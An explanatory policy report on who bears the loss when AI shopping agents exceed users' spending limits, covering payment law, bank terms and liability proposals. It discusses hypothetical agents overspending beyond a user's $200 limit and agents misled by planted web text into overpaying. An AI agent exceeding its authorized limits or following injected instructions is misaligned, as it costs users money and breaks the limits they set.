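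FBT Gibbons points out that x402 gives users, issuers and merchants no right to reverse a payment. If the agent sends $260, the user gets it back only if the shop agrees or a court orders a refund. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind transactions, but most currently do so only in response to a court order or a request from the government or police, so a user who is unhappy with her shoes can't expect that kind of help.

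FBT Gibbons concludes that Regulation E's protection against unauthorized transfers doesn't apply to these payments. The Consumer Bankers Association says only that questions remain about how Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency. The answer may depend on the type of wallet, because a wallet that a company holds for the consumer resembles a consumer account more closely than one she controls with her own key. Even if Regulation E did apply, its exclusion for transfers by people to whom the consumer gave access could leave her with the loss.

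Agency law applies no matter how the agent pays. If the shop saw the $200 limit and took $260 in stablecoins, the user should have a good argument for getting her money back. But she would have to bring the case, whereas with a credit card the shop often has to defend a chargeback.

Shops therefore have a reason to encourage stablecoin payments. In the earlier coat example, the shop made a $60 margin on each undisputed sale but averaged $47.25 because 3% of orders ended in lost disputes. If stablecoin buyers never recovered their money, the shop could offer them a discount of up to $12.75 and still earn at least as much, even before saving on card fees. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for low prices may move payments to systems with fewer protections. An agent that compares only prices would take the discount, and the user might not learn that she had given up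 her card protections until something went wrong.

A user who lets the agent hold stablecoins should put no more in the wallet than she is willing to lose, because the agent can't compensate her either. If the wallet had held only $200, the agent couldn't have paid $260.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Chargeflow explains that under regulation 67 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized if the payer consented in the way she had agreed with her payment provider, usually her bank or card issuer. Someone else may start the payment for her, so it doesn't matter whether the agent is a legal person. The provider normally bears the loss from an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK rules implemented the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), and the test in EU countries is much the same.

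For the shoe purchase, the outcome depends largely on where the user recorded her limit. If she set a $200 limit in her bank's app and the bank let $260 through, she has a strong argument that she never consented to the payment. If she gave the agent general permission in the app and mentioned the $200 only in a chat, the bank can argue that she consented in the agreed way. In the United States, a debit card user could lose in both cases under the official comment on people who exceed their authority.

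A bank might also accuse the user of gross negligence if she pasted her card number and password into a chat. That accusation would be harder to make against a user who connected her agent through a service the bank offers.

European law also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The user has to confirm her identity in two independent ways, for example with her phone and a fingerprint. For online purchases, the check must also link her approval to a specific amount and payee, so an approval of $200 for one shop normally can't cover a $260 charge. This gives European users some protection against overspending, but it works poorly for unattended agents. Visa's live purchases in Europe show that agents can work within these rules, at least when the user approves the agent's instructions with a passkey.

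Authentication also affects who bears the loss. Under article 74 of PSD2, a payer whose provider didn't require strong authentication owes nothing for an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently. If the shop or its payment provider failed to accept strong authentication, it must compensate the payer's provider for the damage. A shop that lets agents avoid the check to save a sale may therefore have to cover the loss itself.

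Neither jurisdiction has yet adapted these rules to agents. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, asked in July 2026 whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments made by agents. The consultation closed on October 6, and Chargeflow had found no Treasury response as of November 16. The EU plans to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation that would apply directly in every member state. European Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but PSD2 still governs a disputed $260 payment.

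## Proposals for who should bear the loss

Current payment rules don't settle who pays when a genuine agent spends $260 against a $200 limit, so lawyers, banks and officials are arguing over what the rule should be. FBT Gibbons calls such orders "misauthorized", meaning that the user delegated something but the result exceeded what she meant to allow. The loss could fall on the user, the agent provider, the merchant, or the issuer and card network, which can spread it over many customers.

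### The case for each party

The user chose to delegate, picked the provider and wrote the instruction. If she never paid for a mistake, she would have little reason to state her limit carefully or to read the order confirmation.

Large US banks have written this view into their contracts. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, sums up their message to customers as "they are on their own." The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) describes the terms Citibank adopted in November. If a customer gives an outside company's agent access to her account, Citibank treats everything the agent does as her own act, and she bears the loss even if someone hacks the agent. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had already changed their terms, and Wells Fargo's changes were due on November 24.

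The argument from choice is reasonable when a customer gives a careless instruction but weak when her provider is hacked, because she can do almost nothing about its security. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers, so a bank can't use its terms to make her pay for a transfer that the act treats as unauthorized.

The agent provider is better placed to prevent mistakes. It has the conversation with the user, sees the order before it goes out, and can correct an error for all its users at once. At The Clearing House's annual conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Large banks own The Clearing House, a payments company, and would presumably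 welcome that rule.

A provider could also insure the risk or add its cost to the subscription price. FBT Gibbons expects that some platforms may accept a capped amount of liability for their agents' errors to win users' trust. Without a cap, a provider would have to worry about users who regret a purchase and call it an error. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium pointed out that if a user builds her own agent, there may be no outside company to pursue.

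The case for making the provider bear the loss would be stronger if merchants paid the provider for sales. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) suggests that shoppers already doubt agents' loyalty. One symposium participant proposed a ban on kickbacks for steering purchases, modeled on US rules for mortgage settlement services.

The merchant could bear the loss because it profits from the sale and is the last party that can stop an order before the goods leave. It may even have caused the problem. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026), a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and founder of Integria AI, imagines a traveler's agent accepting a counteroffer in which the airline's own agent has quietly removed checked bags. Wagman includes the merchant among the parties who might pay in such a case. But FBT Gibbons points out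 that commerce doesn't work if every merchant has to reconstruct the full history of a delegation before shipping.

Issuers and networks are arguably best placed to insure against these losses. An issuer with millions of cardholders can absorb a $60 loss far more easily than one user can, and the user will probably call her bank first anyway. The Consumer Bankers Association credits legal limits on consumers' liability with giving people the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments. Similar protection could give people the confidence to use agents. However, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed, so making the bank pay does little by itself to prevent mistakes. Merchants and cardholders who never deal with agents would also pay for part of the losses.

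### What the banks are asking for

On September 22, 2026, six banks, including Capital One, published principles for purchases by agents. The group also included NatWest and Bank of America, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks want each transaction to carry an auditable record, from the customer's instructions to the agent through to the payment's outcome, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Revell's *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026) adds that the banks fear agents will outpace consumer protections.

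Such a record would help an honest user whose agent ignored her limit, and help a bank reject a false claim. Banks may struggle to get it because, as Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, technology and payment companies are already moving ahead.

Some banks prefer to keep agents out for now. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts. Bank of America is limiting access until it has protocols that establish who is liable for payments an agent authorizes. Banks also have a motive besides liability, since they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

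The Consumer Bankers Association's January paper came out of that symposium, which brought together banks, technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates. The paper concludes that those in the best position to minimize the risks "must do so", but doesn't identify them. It suggests private rules, like those of the card networks, for developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. Participants also discussed state licenses for AI providers, with surety bonds to cover consumers' losses. Bonds would make it more likely that a small provider could pay, but licensing is expensive. The paper estimates that a money transmitter can spend more than $1 million and two years getting licensed across the United States.

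### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested settling such disputes by placing the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and others don't have to pay for it. Wagman proposes the same test for AI agents.

Let *L* be the expected loss per order if nobody takes care. Suppose party *i* can prevent a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of that loss by spending *c*<sub>i</sub> per order. The test places the loss on the party with the largest net saving,

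*p*<sub>i</sub>*L* − *c*<sub>i</sub>.

If prevention would cost every party more than it saves, the loss should fall on whoever can insure against it most cheaply.

Suppose that one agent order in 200 exceeds the user's limit, by $60 on average, so *L* is $0.30. Suppose also that each precaution below prevents 90% of the loss. The costs are invented, but their rough sizes seem plausible:

| Precaution | Cost per order | Net saving per order |
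|---|---|---|
| The user spends two minutes checking each order, at $20 an hour | $0.67 | −$0.40 |
| The shop asks the user to confirm, and loses some sales | $2.00 | −$1.73 |
| The shop's software compares the total with a limit it has received | $0.01 | $0.26 |
| The provider's software compares the total with the user's limit | $0.01 | $0.26 |

A company that has both the agent's spending limit and the total it has spent should usually bear the loss, because software can compare the two with much less effort than a person can.

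The provider's software should have stopped the order. If the shop received the $200 limit and ignored it, the shop's software could have stopped it too. It makes sense for the shop to refund the user, because it had the limit and took the money anyway. But if the provider pays nothing, it has less reason to fix software that overspends. Letting the shop recover half its loss from the provider would give both companies a reason to prevent overspending, although a network would have to do this automatically, because $30 is too little to sue over.

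If the shop couldn't see the limit, it had no easy way to prevent the loss. The agent's provider had both the user's instruction and the price, so it should pay. But if the limit was in an AP2 payment mandate and the credential provider released a token for $260 anyway, the credential provider should pay, because it only had to compare that amount with the limit and got it wrong. A user who runs an agent she built herself would bear her own loss.

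When an agent is manipulated, whoever planted the text could most easily have avoided the loss. If that was a fraudulent merchant that has since disappeared, card rules generally leave its acquirer with the unpaid chargebacks. This is a good result because the acquirer chose to do business with the merchant. But if text on one website leads an agent to overpay at an honest shop, neither the shop nor its acquirer could have known. The agent's provider should be next in line for the loss because it chooses the model, and the AP2 security tests found that some models are far easier to mislead than others. A provider that saves money by using an easily misled model should bear the resulting losses, particularly as most users have no way to compare models on this point.

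The test gives a less clear answer when instructions are vague. The Consumer Bankers Association describes a user who asks for groceries without mentioning how little freezer space she has. Only she knows that, so she should bear the loss. Wagman's example is harder. A user asks for a family vacation for up to $5,000, and the agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. If she stated the dates, the provider's software misread them and the provider should pay. If she never mentioned the beach, the software could have asked about it, but it could also have asked dozens of other questions.

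Having the agent ask the user before buying anything that can't be returned is an inexpensive precaution that covers many of these cases. Wagman would let the user require this in the mandate. A provider that skips this step should bear the loss from a mistaken nonrefundable purchase. If the agent buys the wrong shoes and the shop will take them back, the loss is only the return postage, which the user can reasonably pay.

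The test helps more with writing rules in advance than with judging disputes afterwards, because nobody can estimate every party's costs for each disputed purchase.

### Terms that make the user responsible

Providers can try to reverse these results in their terms of service. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that companies disclaim responsibility for transactions between users and merchants, but it sees two possible obstacles.

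A court may refuse to enforce a contract term that it finds unconscionable, which in most states means that the bargaining process was unfair and the term is grossly one-sided. Participants at the bankers' symposium observed that consumers rarely read these contracts and have little power to change them. A term that makes the user responsible for everything, including the provider's own bugs, therefore looks vulnerable to this challenge. A court would probably be more willing to enforce a term that caps the provider's liability at the purchase price.

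The Future of Privacy Forum also argues that providers can't use their terms to remove a user's right under UETA to undo certain mistakes. This may help users less than it seems to, because the right covers only dealings with somebody else's program. The user would first have to persuade a court that the shopping agent is the provider's program, not hers, and that she made the error, not the software.

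Even an unenforceable disclaimer can protect a provider if nobody challenges it. The symposium participants doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, partly because many online services require arbitration and prohibit class actions. But the provider's contract with the user doesn't bind the shop, so the shop could still bring its own claim if the law gave it one.

OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet are more limited, at least as Wagman describes them. They leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve the existing card dispute protections. Those protections don't clearly cover a purchase where the merchant delivered what the agent ordered but the order didn't follow the user's instructions.

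### Protecting merchants that check

A safe harbor rule based on the verification methods available to merchants would be easier to apply than the cheapest-avoider test. If a user later disputed an agent's permission to place an order, the merchant would keep its money only if it had run an agreed set of checks on that order.

3-D Secure already works much like this for fraud. If the issuer authenticates the cardholder, liability for a fraud dispute generally moves from the shop to the issuer. The shop often gets the same protection if it tried to authenticate the cardholder but the issuer didn't participate. A shop that didn't try generally remains liable, even if the check would have missed the thief. This protection doesn't cover complaints about the goods.

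The card industry applied a similar principle to chip cards. Under its liability shift, Wagman explains, the party that hadn't adopted chip technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave it a powerful incentive to upgrade. For instance, if the issuer had provided a chip card but the shop could only swipe the magnetic stripe, the shop generally paid.

Under both precedents, liability doesn't depend on whether the missing check would have prevented the particular loss, which keeps down the cost of resolving disputes. A rule for mandates should work the same way, but only for disputes about what the missing check covers. A shop that never compared the cart with the list of permitted items should bear the loss in disputes about items, but not in disputes about a price limit that AP2 sends to someone else.

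With 3-D Secure, however, the issuer decides whether the cardholder is genuine, so it pays for its own mistake. A shop checks a checkout mandate itself, and no other company would want to pay just because the shop says the mandate was valid. The shop would have to prove that from its records.

The rule also has to determine who pays in the merchant's place:

| What went wrong, although the shop's checks passed | Who could pay instead |
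|---|---|
| The provider signed limits that the user hadn't approved | The agent provider |
| The credential provider released a payment above the maximum | The credential provider |
| A thief approved the mandate with a stolen key | The issuer, or the company that vouched for the key |
| Planted text changed the agent's choice | Whoever planted it, or else the agent provider |
| The order fit limits that the user approved and understood | The user, after any return the shop allows |

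Without the second column, a safe harbor would mostly be a way of charging users for other companies' mistakes.

If two-thirds of the lost disputes in the earlier coat example were about the agent's permission, and the protection let the shop keep those sales, the shop's average profit would rise by $8.50 per order, to $55.75.

### Objections and replies

At $8.50 per order, a shop with 5,000 agent orders a year would gain $42,500, which should pay for the software, but a shop with 20 would gain only $170, which wouldn't. The rule could therefore help large retailers and leave small ones with the disputes. But payment processors can run the checks for thousands of shops at once, and regulators or networks could phase in the rule. When US networks introduced the chip card rule in 2015, they gave fuel stations extra time to replace their pumps, eventually until 2021. The Payments Association's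 *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes merchants as "waiting to be told what to move towards", and with a clear list of checks they would at least know what to buy.

Most agent orders still arrive without a mandate, so many shops can't run the checks, and it would be unfair to make them bear the loss for that. The chip card rule, which could put the loss on either side, suggests a remedy. If a shop accepts mandates and the provider doesn't send one, the provider should bear the loss from a disputed order. This would be hard to enforce against a provider outside the card networks' programs, so it may need legislation.

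A safe harbor would also give more power to whoever defines the checks. Visa and Mastercard could require their own products, charge for each protected order or exclude small providers. The Consumer Bankers Association acknowledges that standard-setting organizations may favor their developers and undervalue consumer protection. Wagman thinks private standards handle identity and payment flows well but liability poorly, because every company helping to write them would prefer that someone else bear the loss. Lawmakers could decide who pays and leave the technical format to a standards body, as long as any processor can implement it without buying a network's service. That would reduce the problem, but the networks would still know the format best and have the most staff to send to standards meetings.

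The objection on behalf of users is the most serious. As in the earlier camera example, a misleading approval screen may lead a user to accept a maximum above her own limit. The shop then runs every check and keeps the money. A safe harbor is defensible here only if it protects the shop but not the company that ran the approval screen, because that company wrote the explanation and could have pointed out the difference at almost no cost. The rule should also exclude mandates with no limits, since checking them proves little. Lawmakers could go further and cap the user's own share at $50, the existing cap for unauthorized credit card use, which would still give her some reason to read the screen.

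Some of the symposium participants doubted that regulators could produce the best behavior by shifting liability. That doubt is fair where nobody knows how to prevent the harm, as with prompt injection, but much less convincing where the precaution is comparing two numbers.

### Proposals pending in late 2026

The UK government is the most likely to act soon. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Treasury sees a "major opportunity" for the UK to lead in payments by agents. In a consultation that closed in October, the Treasury proposed keeping the main principles and consumer protections in legislation but moving more of the detailed requirements into the handbook of the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA could then change a rule on agents' payments without waiting for Parliament. An FCA review led by Sheldon Mills has also examined how AI will affect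 retail financial services, and Pinsent Masons suggests that the rules on consent and liability may need updating.

In the United States, the Consumer Bankers Association predicted in January that immediate federal action was unlikely, and only a small minority of participants in its symposium wanted legislation. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, who worried in June that the law might not be ready for cases where an agent's payment goes wrong. The AI AGENT Act, pending in the Senate, would produce better records for disputes over such payments.

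*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents are unfair. If regulators reject those policies, banks will have a stronger reason to seek payment from agent providers or to keep agents out of customers' accounts.
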